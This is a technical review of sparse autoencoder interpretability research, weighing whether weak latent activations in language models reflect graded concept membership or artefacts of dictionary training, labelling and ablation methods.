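A weak correlation between the two latents' strengths doesn't prove that the specific latent suppresses the general one, since suppression would tend to make the correlation negative. The strengths can also differ for good reasons. In an example from Grandien and colleagues, a model may be more certain that it sees an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. But if soft absorption occurs in language models, some weak activations are clear cases of the labelled concept, and their values are low because a more specific latent is present, not because the concept is present to a lesser degree.

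## The view that weak activations are real cases of the concept

On the graded membership view, by contrast, a weak activation is accurate because the input is a weaker example of the concept. This view combines several claims, and evidence for one does not always support the others.

The strength of a latent labelled "anger" might reflect the model's confidence that someone is angry, so that "Fine, do what you want" activates it weakly because the speaker may or may not be angry. It might reflect intensity, so that "slightly annoyed" activates it less than "furious", even though both phrases clearly describe anger. It might reflect how typical the case is, so that a shouting driver activates it more than an indignant letter to a newspaper. The latent might also represent a broader concept than its label, such as strong negative emotion in general, in which case it will also activate on grief.

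A wider concept explains why some text doesn't match the label, but not why the activation is weak. A latent for negative emotion could fire as strongly on grief as on anger. Explaining weak activations also requires one of the other three claims, for example that grief is a less typical case of negative emotion.

The claims also differ on how often the concept should be present. If strength reflects intensity, a careful scorer should find anger in every decile, because mild anger is still anger. If strength reflects confidence, anger should often be missing. For example, it should be absent in three out of four cases where the activation corresponds to a one-in-four chance that it is present.

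### Strength as confidence

By that standard, the low specificity of the Arabic-script latent at weak activations doesn't count against it. When the latent activates weakly, the odds of Arabic are 1 to 3, about 256 times the odds for a random token (about 1 to 770). A strong activation raises them by a further factor of 147, to 49 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, the weak activation provides more than half as much evidence as the strong one.

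A single token doesn't always show which script it belongs to. Bricken and colleagues explain that the tokenizer often splits an Arabic letter into two tokens, and that the latent typically fires only on the second. The letter ث, for example, consists of the bytes D8 and AB. The Cyrillic letter Ы also ends in AB, so only the token before AB shows which script it belongs to. A small model may not always use that information well, and two models trained on the same text could differ in how well they use it. This might be why the second model's Arabic latent was more specific at low activations.

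Two other latents from the same study fit the confidence claim. The DNA latent sometimes stays at zero on the first few tokens of a sequence, when there is little evidence that the letters are DNA. "CAT", for instance, could be part of a gene or an ordinary word. The base64 latent raises the probability of distinctively base64 tokens more than it does for tokens such as "fr", which is also an abbreviation for French. Bricken and colleagues suggest that whether a token belongs to base64 is more a matter of degree than whether it belongs to Arabic script.

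But the calculation for Arabic only shows that an outside observer could use the activation as evidence. Random leaks would also make strong activations more reliable than weak ones, so the observer could use activations as evidence in that case too. The confidence claim requires the model itself to be uncertain, which should show in its predictions.

The model's confidence also can't explain every weak activation. The first-position latent that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small fires weakly on many later tokens, and it is hard to see why the model would represent a token in the middle of a text as possibly the first. Templeton and colleagues don't expect very weak activations to be especially meaningful.

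### Landmarks, through-holes and a DNA prefix

The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fires weakly on related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments, and apparently on other San Francisco landmarks. A single wider label for these is hard to find, because Alcatraz and a similar bridge in another country are neither the same kind of structure nor in the same place. They look more like cases that each share something different with the Golden Gate Bridge, which supports the claim about central examples.

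Overlapping features could produce the same arrangement. Suppose the encoder direction overlaps by 0.2 with each of three features (bridges, San Francisco and monuments), and each feature has strength 3 when present. A separate feature for the Golden Gate Bridge adds 5 to the activation. With no bias, the Golden Gate Bridge gives an activation of 6.8, a monument in San Francisco 1.2, and an ordinary bridge elsewhere 0.6. One could equally describe the 0.6 as interference from the bridge feature or as a slight resemblance to the Golden Gate Bridge.

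The transit latent, which fires weakly on instructions about through-holes, is a better candidate for a concept wider than its label. Templeton and colleagues report that it fires strongly even on wormholes. These aren't transit infrastructure in any ordinary sense, so the broader idea of passage through something may fit both the strong and the weak activations. Unlike the original label, this broader concept implies that the latent should also fire on some doorways, keyholes and drinking straws. If it stayed at zero on all of these, the weak activations on through-holes would need another explanation.

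The evidence for the DNA latent depends less on a reader's sense of what is related. Bricken and colleagues used a proxy that classified text as DNA only if it was a string of the letters A, T, C and G. All ten random examples with activations above 6 were DNA, but much of the text with weaker activations failed the proxy's test. The researchers examined a sample of the disagreements and found that the latent had correctly indicated DNA in all but two, and that the proxy had usually been too strict.

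One activation was on the characters '- in "5'-TCT". Biologists write 5' for one end of a DNA strand, so a sequence is likely to follow. The prefix itself isn't DNA, and the proxy counted the activation as an error. But when the researchers set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting the letters that followed. The latent had helped the model anticipate the DNA, even though the marked characters alone would look unrelated to the label.

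We can't tell from one example how common such cases are among weak activations, but this one shows that an activation isn't necessarily false just because the activating token doesn't match the label.

### Labels written from the strongest examples

Labels often leave out marginal cases because they are based on the strongest examples, which are a biased sample. Those examples share the properties that make an example strong, in addition to the properties that all examples of the concept share. Suppose a latent for San Francisco landmarks fires on 10,000 tokens, and the 500 that refer to the Golden Gate Bridge produce the highest activations. Someone who reads only the top 20 examples will see only the bridge and label the latent "Golden Gate Bridge". A strict scorer will then count the other 95% of its activations as errors.

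An explainer model can make the same mistake even when it is given weaker examples. Paulo and colleagues told theirs to write a concise description, not to list possible interpretations, and that it didn't need to mention uninformative examples. If a latent has a clear core and a scattered margin, these instructions favour a label that describes only the core.

Leaving the activation strengths out of the explainer's prompt lowered the median fuzzing and detection scores by only 0.01 each. Strength may still carry information, because both tests check only whether a latent fires. A label such as "the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly other San Francisco landmarks" would score no higher for correctly ranking the bridge above the other landmarks.

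### Labels based on outputs

Some latents are hard to label from the text they fire on because the passages have little in common except what is likely to come next. Paulo and colleagues describe one such latent in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B. The best label they found from its inputs had a detection score of 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But when they activated the latent artificially, the model produced words associated with reputation.

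A latent that predicts words about reputation fires where such a word is likely to come next, as after "The scandal damaged the company's". Sentences on many other subjects could also continue with one of these words. If the latent's strength reflects how likely they are, it will fire weakly wherever they are possible but improbable. Someone looking for mentions of reputation in the preceding text would find none, even though the weak activation would be an accurate estimate of that low probability.

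To test labels of this kind, Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring. They let the model write one continuation normally and another while they artificially activate the latent. A second language model reads each continuation, and they measure how probable it then finds the label $z$:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with intervention})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big].$$

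For example, raising the label's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds about 6.9 to the score. A large enough intervention on almost any latent could make the model produce the same few words every time, which would be easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions that change the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount.

Labels for the latents of a trained SAE scored higher than labels for the latents of a randomly initialised SAE. Intervention scores also correlated slightly negatively with fuzzing scores, so latents that were hard to describe by their inputs tended to be a little easier to describe by their effects. Some apparently meaningless latents may therefore have the wrong kind of label.

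The intervention results are weaker evidence about what weak activations mean. The effects were easier to interpret when the interventions were stronger, and a latent may have a different effect when it is only weakly active. The correlation between input and output label quality was also slight, so many latents with poor input labels presumably have poor output labels too.

Input and output labels often agree. Bricken and colleagues had Claude explain latents from the text on which they fired, then use the explanation to judge which tokens each latent made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing and 58% for neurons. This result is consistent with exceptions like the latent for reputation, but the text that activates a typical latent does help predict which tokens it makes more likely.

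### Typicality in people and in models

The claim about central examples resembles a well-established finding that people consider some members of a category better examples than others. In the 1970s, psychologists asked people how good an example each item was of its category. People considered robins typical birds and oranges typical fruit, but they considered squash a poor example of a fruit. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) combined three of these studies into a set of 1,049 items in 34 categories and tested whether more than 40 language models represent the same differences in typicality.

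One study measured the cosine similarity between a model's vector for an item, such as "robin", and its vector for the category name, "bird". It then compared the resulting ranking within each category with people's ranking of how typical the items are. The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT, an older model designed to represent text rather than generate it, and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. These figures are for the input vectors, before any context is added. The correlations were generally even weaker in the layers that best separated the categories.

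The models did much better at sorting items into categories. The best layers reached about 0.55 on average, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that the models capture the boundaries of human categories but mostly miss their internal structure.

Bolik and colleagues repeated the test with SAEs for models ranging from GPT-2 small to Gemma 3 27B. They put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which latents fired on it. They measured the overlap between an item and its category name as the number of latents that fired on both divided by the number that fired on either. For most categories, the rank correlations between this overlap and human typicality judgments fluctuated around zero. The overlap generally followed the models' own similarities more closely than it followed human judgments.

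These results are evidence against the idea that models arrange whole concepts around the same central examples as people do. They are much weaker evidence about how strongly a single latent activates, because neither study measured that.

Cosine similarity depends on all the features in the two vectors. Suppose the vector for "robin" contains 0.9 units of a bird feature and 3 units of other, perpendicular features, while "penguin" contains 0.5 units of the bird feature and 1 unit of others. If the vector for "bird" contains only the bird feature, its cosine similarity is 0.29 with "robin" and 0.45 with "penguin". A latent that measured the bird feature perfectly would rank the robin first, as people do, but cosine similarity ranks the penguin first.

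The overlap between sets of latents does not depend on how strongly each latent fires. A bird latent that fires at 0.9 on "robin" and at 0.1 on "penguin" counts the same for both. Any single latent also has little effect on the overlap. If "bird" and an item each activate 100 latents and share 40, their overlap is 40/160, or 0.25. If an unrelated latent replaced the bird latent in the item's set, the overlap would fall only to 39/161, or 0.24.

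Typicality also has little to do with the other claims. A penguin is certainly a bird, so a latent that reflected confidence could fire as strongly on penguins as on robins. One of the three psychological studies, by McCloskey and Glucksberg, recorded both how typical an item was of a category and how certain people were that it belonged. Comparing both ratings for its 449 items with the activation strength of individual latents could therefore help separate confidence from typicality.

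### When context changes the activation

Bolik and colleagues' other main experiment bears more directly on what happens near the cut-off. They took 200 nouns, added up to five compatible adjectives to each, and checked which of the latents that fired on the noun alone still fired on the noun with adjectives. Adding adjectives typically turned off between 20% and 60% of these latents. But Bolik and colleagues note that a yellow shovel is just as much a shovel as any other.

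Bolik and colleagues then looked at the pre-activations of the lost latents in Gemma 3 270M. Of those that had been active earlier in the model's computation, around 80% had pre-activations close to zero on the noun, and only a few had strongly negative ones. They conclude that counting latents as simply on or off "masks a more graded picture".

These results only partly support the graded membership view. Pre-activations vary by degree, and the set of active latents can change a lot because some of them cross a threshold. But if a latent's strength measured how clearly something was a shovel, mentioning a colour shouldn't lower it. Either many of the lost latents represented something other than the noun's meaning, or their strength depends on context in ways unrelated to membership. Bolik and colleagues found that automatic labels fitted the lost latents slightly less well than those that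 remained, and suggest that some of the lost latents may be easier to describe by their effects on the model's output.

### Comparing strength with graded ratings

A direct test would compare how strongly a latent activates on each example with separate ratings of how certain, intense and typical the concept is in that example. Templeton and colleagues' ratings for four latents come closest, but they measured only how well the text matched a description. A low rating could mean that the concept was uncertain, mild or atypical in the text, or that the description was wrong.

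*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches individual latents to concepts that people marked in images. It also checks whether a matched latent responds in the right direction when two images differ in only one concept. But the annotations record only whether a concept is present, and the matching treats each activation as either on or off.

Paulo and colleagues collected human ratings of how well a label fitted each of 700 snippets, on a four-point scale from "not related" through "vaguely related" to a full description of the activating tokens. They averaged the ratings for each of 81 latents and used the averages to check their automatic scores. One could use the ratings for single snippets to test whether the "vaguely related" ones came mainly from weak activations.

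Other studies correlate activations with predictions, but these correlations can be high even if the predictions contain no information about how strongly the latent fires. Bricken and colleagues had Claude use a written explanation of a latent to predict its activation on 540 tokens, and half of the text came from across the latent's range. They also found a correlation of 0.74 between the Arabic latent's activation and a token's Arabic score over 40 million tokens. In both cases, much of the correlation may come from separating tokens on which the latent fires from those on which it doesn't.

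Paulo and colleagues make this point about sparse latents in general, and a short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a latent fires rarely, and its non-zero activations have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. A prediction that is right about whether the latent fires, but gives the same value every time it does, has a correlation with the true activations of approximately

$$\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + s^2}} .$$

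If $s$ is half of $\mu$, the correlation is 0.89, and if they are equal it is still 0.71. Testing whether strength reflects degree would require calculating the correlation among the non-zero activations alone.

### Labels wide enough to fit anything

Widening a label can correct a real mistake, but it can also hide the absence of any pattern, because a broad enough label will always cover both the strong and the weak examples. For example, one of Paulo and colleagues' automatic labels begins with "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which would fit almost any paragraph.

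It helps to compare how often a label fits the weak activations with how often it fits random text. For example, "San Francisco landmarks" might fit 40% of a latent's weak activations and 0.01% of random snippets, while "places and objects" fits 95% of the weak activations and 50% of random snippets. The second label has a much higher specificity, but it is less than twice as likely to fit a weak activation as a random snippet, while the first is 4,000 times as likely. A wider label for the DNA latent that includes spaces and the 5' prefix would also pass this test, because it still excludes nearly all other text.

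Broad labels can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because a marked word such as "is" is easy to recognise as a linking verb, but only 0.43 on detection, where no words are marked. In that test, the scorer rejected text where the latent fired and accepted unrelated sentences with other verbs.

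Random text is easy to rule out, so Paulo and colleagues suggest using latents with similar decoder directions to find harder counterexamples. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels didn't distinguish such latents. For the Golden Gate Bridge latent, a fair test of "San Francisco landmarks" would include text about San Francisco that mentions no landmarks, and text about famous landmarks in other cities. The label should also be written from different weak examples than those used to test it. Otherwise, someone could read a weak example about through-holes, add through-holes to a transit latent's label, and count the same example as a success.

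## Whether weak activations go away when the dictionary is built differently

If weak activations that don't fit their labels are errors of the method, a better method should produce fewer of them, but if they are real, lesser cases of a concept, removing them should lose information. Gated, JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries don't show which is true, because their latents still fire at a range of strengths. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) removed this range by forcing every activation to be 0 or 1.

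### Dictionaries that are only on or off

Most of the experiments used skip-transcoders, which are transcoders with an extra linear path from input to output. One latent in an ordinary TopK skip-transcoder for SmolLM2 135M illustrates the problem they were meant to address. In the top seven deciles of its activations, the latent seems to fire on several kinds of token inside the documentation of Python functions. In the lower deciles, it also fires on a wide range of text unrelated to code. Its automatic label mentions special characters and symbols used for comments, code blocks, parameters and mathematical operations.

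Their binary version selects latents with TopK and then sets every positive value to 1. A latent therefore adds the same decoder vector each time it fires. Setting the values to 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.

To compare binary and continuous transcoders, the researchers sampled 100 latents from each of four layers and scored their labels with the detection and fuzzing tests. In the 135M model, binary transcoders matched or beat continuous ones on fuzzing at every layer and every value of $k$ when all latents counted equally. When latents were weighted by how often they fired, the binary transcoders often scored lower.

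The reason seems to be a group of latents that fire very often. In layer 9, the most frequent binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous latent fired on more than 10%. The frequent latents tended to have low scores. One of them fired throughout passages about dieting, a cyclone and the visitor centre of the United States Capitol.

Binary transcoders also reconstructed less of the component's output, and replacing the component with them harmed the model's predictions more. Quirke and colleagues therefore don't recommend them for most purposes.

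The result for frequency-weighted scores is less secure than the one for unweighted scores. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2 1.7B, the binary transcoder scored higher on both:

| F1 score, SmolLM2 1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, latents counted equally | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Detection, latents counted equally | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.70 | 0.67 |

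Weighted scores from a sample of 100 latents can also depend heavily on which latents are sampled. Suppose a dictionary has 32,000 latents and 32 are active on each token, so the average latent fires on 0.1% of tokens. If the sample includes one that fires on half of all tokens, that latent gets about 83% of the total weight. Repeating the training with three seeds, as the researchers did for the smaller model, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

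### Where the uninterpretable activations went

We can't tell from the higher unweighted scores whether the weak activations were false firings or real minor cases, because binary training discourages both. Suppose a binary latent's decoder vector has length 1, and we count its error separately from that of the other latents. Firing when its feature is absent adds 1 to the squared error, compared with about 0.003 for an average false firing of a ReLU latent in the earlier random-leak example. If the feature is present with a strength of 0.3, firing leaves an error of 0.49, while staying at zero leaves 0.09. Staying at zero gives the smaller error whenever the feature is present with a strength below 0.5.

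Some binary latents seem to miss cases of their concept. One latent that fires on words for searching had perfect fuzzing and detection scores, but Quirke and colleagues found several uses of "search" and related words on which it stayed at zero. The scores didn't reflect these misses because the random non-activating passages used in scoring rarely contained such words.

Quirke and colleagues suggest that training moved the uninterpretable information from the weak activations into the very frequent latents. They suspect, but say they can't prove, that any method of breaking activations into parts will mix some meanings. If they are right, the unrelated weak activations weren't simply mistakes, because they contained information that the reconstruction needed.

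The frequent latents could also be compensating for magnitudes that a binary latent can't record. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 on half of its tokens and 3 on the other half. A single binary latent does best by adding 2 each time, which leaves a squared error of 1 on each token. A continuous latent could record both strengths exactly. A binary dictionary would need a second latent for the strong cases to do the same, and it would need extra latents for every other feature whose strength varies.

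The dictionary could do this with fewer latents if each one corrected many features at once, for example by adjusting the output on tokens where everything is stronger than usual. Such latents would fire on a large share of tokens, which would have nothing in common that a label could describe. The latents would be uninterpretable even though they encoded the ordinary strengths of interpretable features. Quirke and colleagues think some concepts are better expressed as continuous values, and they propose dictionaries that mix binary and continuous latents.

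TopK may also encourage frequent latents in a binary dictionary, because latents that do little harm on most tokens would be useful for filling spare places. In a continuous dictionary, the leaks that fill these places can be close to zero, but in a binary one, each selected latent with a positive pre-activation adds its full decoder vector.

One of their experiments counts somewhat against padding. They sorted the latents of a binary transcoder by fuzzing score, divided them into groups with about equal total firings, and zeroed one group at a time. Every group had nearly the same effect on the model's predictions except two groups of very interpretable latents, so interpretability was related to effect only at that extreme. Latents with poor labels therefore seem to matter to the reconstruction. But zeroing a latent that fires on half of all tokens also changes the average output, which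 could harm predictions even if the latent contained no information about particular tokens.

The two main explanations for the frequent binary latents lead to different predictions about when those latents fire. If they carry content that weak activations used to carry, they should fire mostly on tokens where the continuous dictionary has many weak activations. If they instead make up for lost magnitudes, their firing should follow the strengths of the continuous dictionary's strong activations. Quirke and colleagues did not test either prediction. Their results show that removing weak activations has a drawback, but it could come from strong activations losing their exact values.

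### Synthetic data with known features

With synthetic data, researchers choose the features and know when each one is present, so a wrong label can't cause an apparent error. The standard data in *SynthSAEBench* also contain few weak cases. When present, the features have average strengths between 4 and 5, mostly with standard deviations around 0.5, although a specific feature's strength also depends on the strength of the general feature above it. If an SAE trained on these data often fires at 0.3, graded membership is unlikely to be the reason.

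*SynthSAEBench* trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents each and matched every latent to the feature closest to its decoder direction. None of the five kinds was perfect. SAEs with more active latents detected more of the true cases, but more of their firings were wrong. Matryoshka SAEs identified the features best, despite their comparatively poor reconstructions.

The benchmark counts any activation above zero as a firing, so its precision score measures specificity over the whole range without separating weak activations from strong ones. These results show that the method alone can produce wrong firings, even without mistaken labels or many lesser cases. They don't show that the wrong firings are mostly weak, but calculating precision for each activation decile would be an easy way to check this with the data.

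*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds reference points to the same data, including an SAE with random weights and an oracle. The random SAE's threshold lets about 25 latents fire on each input. The oracle is given the first 4,096 feature directions and returns their exact strengths, so its precision is 1 at every activation strength. Comparing a trained SAE with both, decile by decile, would show over how much of its activation range it does better than the random SAE.

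A result in *SynthSAEBench* complicates the claim that better inference would remove false activations. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, much as gradient pursuit does, instead of in a single pass, reconstructed the data very well but learned the true features poorly. According to *SynthSAEBench*, they used the noise from overlapping features to improve the reconstruction. The earlier experiments with gradient pursuit kept the dictionary fixed. Training the dictionary together with a more powerful inference method can make the latents worse.

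*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used simpler synthetic data, with 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 present at a time. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and of active latents. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

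When some features were far more common than others, as seems to be the case in language models, TopK recovered 43% of them and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so their reconstruction quality did not reflect the difference in how many features they recovered.

We can't expect a latent that matches no feature to have weak activations that fit its label, so in that respect these results support the view that the dictionary causes the problem. But Korznikov and colleagues measured only the directions of the latents in this experiment, not when they fired, so we can't tell, even from the TopK result, whether weak activations were accurate.

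The formula for random leaks suggests that many of the activations an encoder keeps would be false. With 20 features of strength 1 in 100 dimensions, the leak into a latent has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20/100} = 0.45$, almost three times as large as in the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions. A one-pass encoder that reads along the exact feature directions and keeps about 20 latents per input would need a cut-off of about 1.18, and about 13 of the 20 would be false. Near the cut-off, only 16% of activations would be correct, compared with 91% at a reading of 2.

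However, this setting is unusually difficult. O'Neill and colleagues assumed a condition for sparse recovery that requires roughly $K \log(N/K)$ dimensions, which here is about 102, slightly more than the 100 available. False firings may not be this common in a large model.

### Random dictionaries

For language models, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. A "frozen decoder" SAE keeps its random decoder directions, and a "frozen encoder" SAE keeps its random encoder directions and learns only thresholds and a decoder. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

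GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 latents from each SAE using up to 15 of each latent's strongest examples, then tried to tell activating from non-activating text. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma, accuracy averaged 0.90 for the trained version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. About 30% of the latents with frozen encoders scored above 0.7.

The soft-frozen result is less striking than it looks. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. A random starting direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so training can give the latent an overlap of about 0.6 with that feature, nearly 30 times the typical overlap between random directions. The permitted adjustments may therefore be large enough to represent much of what an ordinary SAE learns, although Korznikov and colleagues describe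 them as vanishingly small.

The encoder can change freely in both the soft-frozen and the frozen-decoder versions, so the frozen encoder is the more relevant control for weak activations. Its latents were clearly worse on average, but some still received good labels. A random direction overlaps with some features more than others by chance, so its strongest activations may all come from one feature, while weaker overlaps with many other features produce the rest.

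Korznikov and colleagues tested the labels on text that activated the latents at varying strengths, but they didn't report the scores by strength. As with the food label, a label could score 0.90 and still fail on the weakest fifth of a latent's activations. We can't tell from these averages whether training improves weak activations, strong ones or both.

They came closest to examining weak activations in an appendix on CLIP, where they compared pretrained SAEs with untrained ones with random weights and showed images from the 100th, 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of each latent's activation. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 seemed to show clearer concepts, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They judged the images by eye and did not score the percentiles separately, so this is at most a hint that the difference between trained and random latents is unclear over much of the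 range.

### Random language models

A stricter control keeps the SAE design the same but removes everything the language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The scores fell almost to chance only when they replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

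The likely reason is that text is already sparse before a model processes it. If an input vector is a sum of a few directions, $x = \sum_j a_j d_j$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = \sum_j a_j\,(W d_j).$$

The same few features are present with the same strengths, and only their directions have changed. Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps, but toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks can preserve or strengthen this structure. Heap and colleagues do not establish which effect matters more in their language models.

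Heap and colleagues found that latents in random models were usually simple. One fired on "Stark", whether it was part of Starkville, Tony Stark or the name of a lighting company. They also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, which suggests more abstract latents, but stayed low in random models. They leave open the possibility that SAEs learn more from trained models, and claim only that the average label scores don't show it.

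Models with random weights could be an especially useful baseline for weak activations, because they haven't learned to estimate how likely, intense or typical a concept is. If a "Stark" latent in such a model fires weakly on an unrelated word, the activation can't be a learned signal that the word is a marginal case of "Stark". The decline in label accuracy from strong to weak activations in these models would therefore show how far accuracy can fall without learned degrees of a concept.

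Heap and colleagues reported label scores for whole latents, and their measure of spread used only each latent's strongest examples, so they did not measure this decline. Their results show that a good overall score is weak evidence that a latent matches something the model learned. They don't show whether labels fit weak activations better in trained models than in random ones. A large difference would support graded membership.

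### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

If weak activations depend on accidents of training, another dictionary for the same model should have different weak activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE.

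By this standard, two TopK SAEs for a layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their 32,768 latents, and SAEs with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. The shared fraction fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, the design that Gao and colleagues credit with removing spurious small activations.

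Labels for shared latents were better on average, but some unshared latents had good labels too. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.87. Its closest partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of longer words. A latent like this probably reflects something real in the text, even though the other training run didn't isolate it.

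Paulo and Belrose compared directions and labels, not activations, so their results don't show whether shared latents agree when they fire weakly. Agreement would not be strong evidence against interference, because both SAEs read the same vectors. If the leaks are random, the correlation between two latents' interference is about the cosine similarity of their encoder directions, which is 0.7 at the threshold and close to 1 for nearly identical latents. Disagreement would be more informative. If two latents agree on the strong cases but one fires weakly on a set of texts where the other doesn't fire, those weak activations probably reflect the dictionary or its cut-offs more than how strongly the concept is present in the model.

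Two dictionaries can also differ without either being wrong. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated for each latent how likely a similar one is to reappear in another training run. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents each had little effect and mostly responded to uncommon words or spellings, but together they reflected small groups of dimensions that reappeared across seeds. In a synthetic model, SAEs found the right group of dimensions but divided it into different latents each time.

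This could change which activations look weak. In the circle of months, one dictionary might have a latent that points exactly at June. With no bias, June would activate it at 1 and April at 0.5. In a second dictionary, the nearest latent might point halfway between June and July, and April would activate it at only 0.26. Both dictionaries would describe the same plane correctly, but the strength assigned to April would depend on where training put the latent. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the stability and effects of whole latents, so it remains unknown how many weak activations arise this way.

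## Whether the model uses weak activations

Comparing dictionaries shows how much weak activations depend on the SAE, but not whether the language model uses them. If removing a latent's weak activations doesn't affect later layers, those activations are unlikely to carry a concept for the model, even if a reader can find one in the text. Removing the DNA latent's activation on the prefix of a DNA sequence, however, made the model worse at predicting the sequence.

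### Removing one latent within one band

To ablate a latent, researchers run the model up to the SAE's layer, compute the activation $f_i$, subtract $f_i u_i$ from the activation vector, and run the remaining layers on the result. To test weak activations, they would do this only on tokens where $f_i$ is in a chosen band, such as the latent's bottom decile, and average the increase in the model's loss, which is the negative log probability of the correct next token.

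*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows formally that ablation moves the vector by exactly $f_i$ if $u_i$ has length one. Removing a weak activation therefore always changes the vector only slightly, and small changes tend to have small effects whatever they remove. Weak activations would seem to matter less than strong ones even if the model used all of them.

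Dividing the effect by the size of the change corrects for this only if the two are proportional. If the effect grew with the square of the size, an activation of 0.5 would still seem a tenth as important as one of 5 after the division. The test therefore also needs an equally large change in a control direction, as these invented numbers show:

| | Activation of 0.5 | Activation of 5 |
|---|---|---|
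| Loss increase from ablation | 0.002 | 0.120 |
| Loss increase per unit of change | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| Loss increase from an equal change in a control direction | 0.002 | 0.030 |

The strong activation has four times the effect of its control, while the weak one has no more effect than an arbitrary change of the same size.

In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey points out that a random direction is a weak control. Activation vectors probably vary more in some directions than in others, and SAE latents concentrate in the directions that vary most, so a random change may fall where the model is less sensitive. He therefore added stronger controls. Using an SAE that read from the third layer of a four-layer transformer, he either zeroed or doubled each latent's activation, which moves the vector by the same distance in opposite directions. The results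 generally supported the idea that changing a latent affects the output more than other changes of equal size.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports Lindsey's finding that zeroing a latent harmed the model significantly more than doubling it. Dampening the activation changed the output almost as much as removing it. Perhaps later layers respond mainly to whether a latent is near its usual strength, so a small remaining value has little effect. But Lindsey sampled from all of a latent's non-zero activations, so the average doesn't show the effect of changing only the weak ones.

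A test also has to average over the whole band, because a useful activation can make most individual predictions worse. Suppose a weak activation raises the predicted probability of Arabic from 0.1% to 25%, and Arabic does follow in one case out of four. Ablation then lowers the loss by 0.29 in each of the three cases without Arabic but raises it by 5.5 in the fourth, an average increase of about 1.2.

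If ablating a weak activation raises average loss more than the control does, that is evidence that the model uses the activation. A change in the output isn't enough, because ablation may well change the predictions even if the activation is purely an encoder error. In that case, ablation subtracts something that was never in the vector, which pushes the vector away from the latent's direction.

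The test must also measure an output that the latent could affect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two transcoder latents for "green" that fire on the same token of a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer from green to red. Inhibiting the other had no effect on that question, but on a question about the hexadecimal code for green, it changed the answer to the code for blue. The experiment did not compare weak activations with strong ones, but it shows that a latent can be active without affecting a particular answer, and that a test with only one question could miss what the latent does elsewhere.

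### The Arabic latent at two strengths

Bricken and colleagues ablated their Arabic-script latent in two groups of texts. In one group, its activation on the middle token was about half as strong as in the other. In both groups, the latent helped the model predict Arabic characters, and the only tokens it made less likely were punctuation marks that other scripts share. Its effects were larger where it was more active.

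This is good evidence that the model uses the latent's moderate activations. We can infer little from it about the weakest activations, because half of a strong activation is still far above them.

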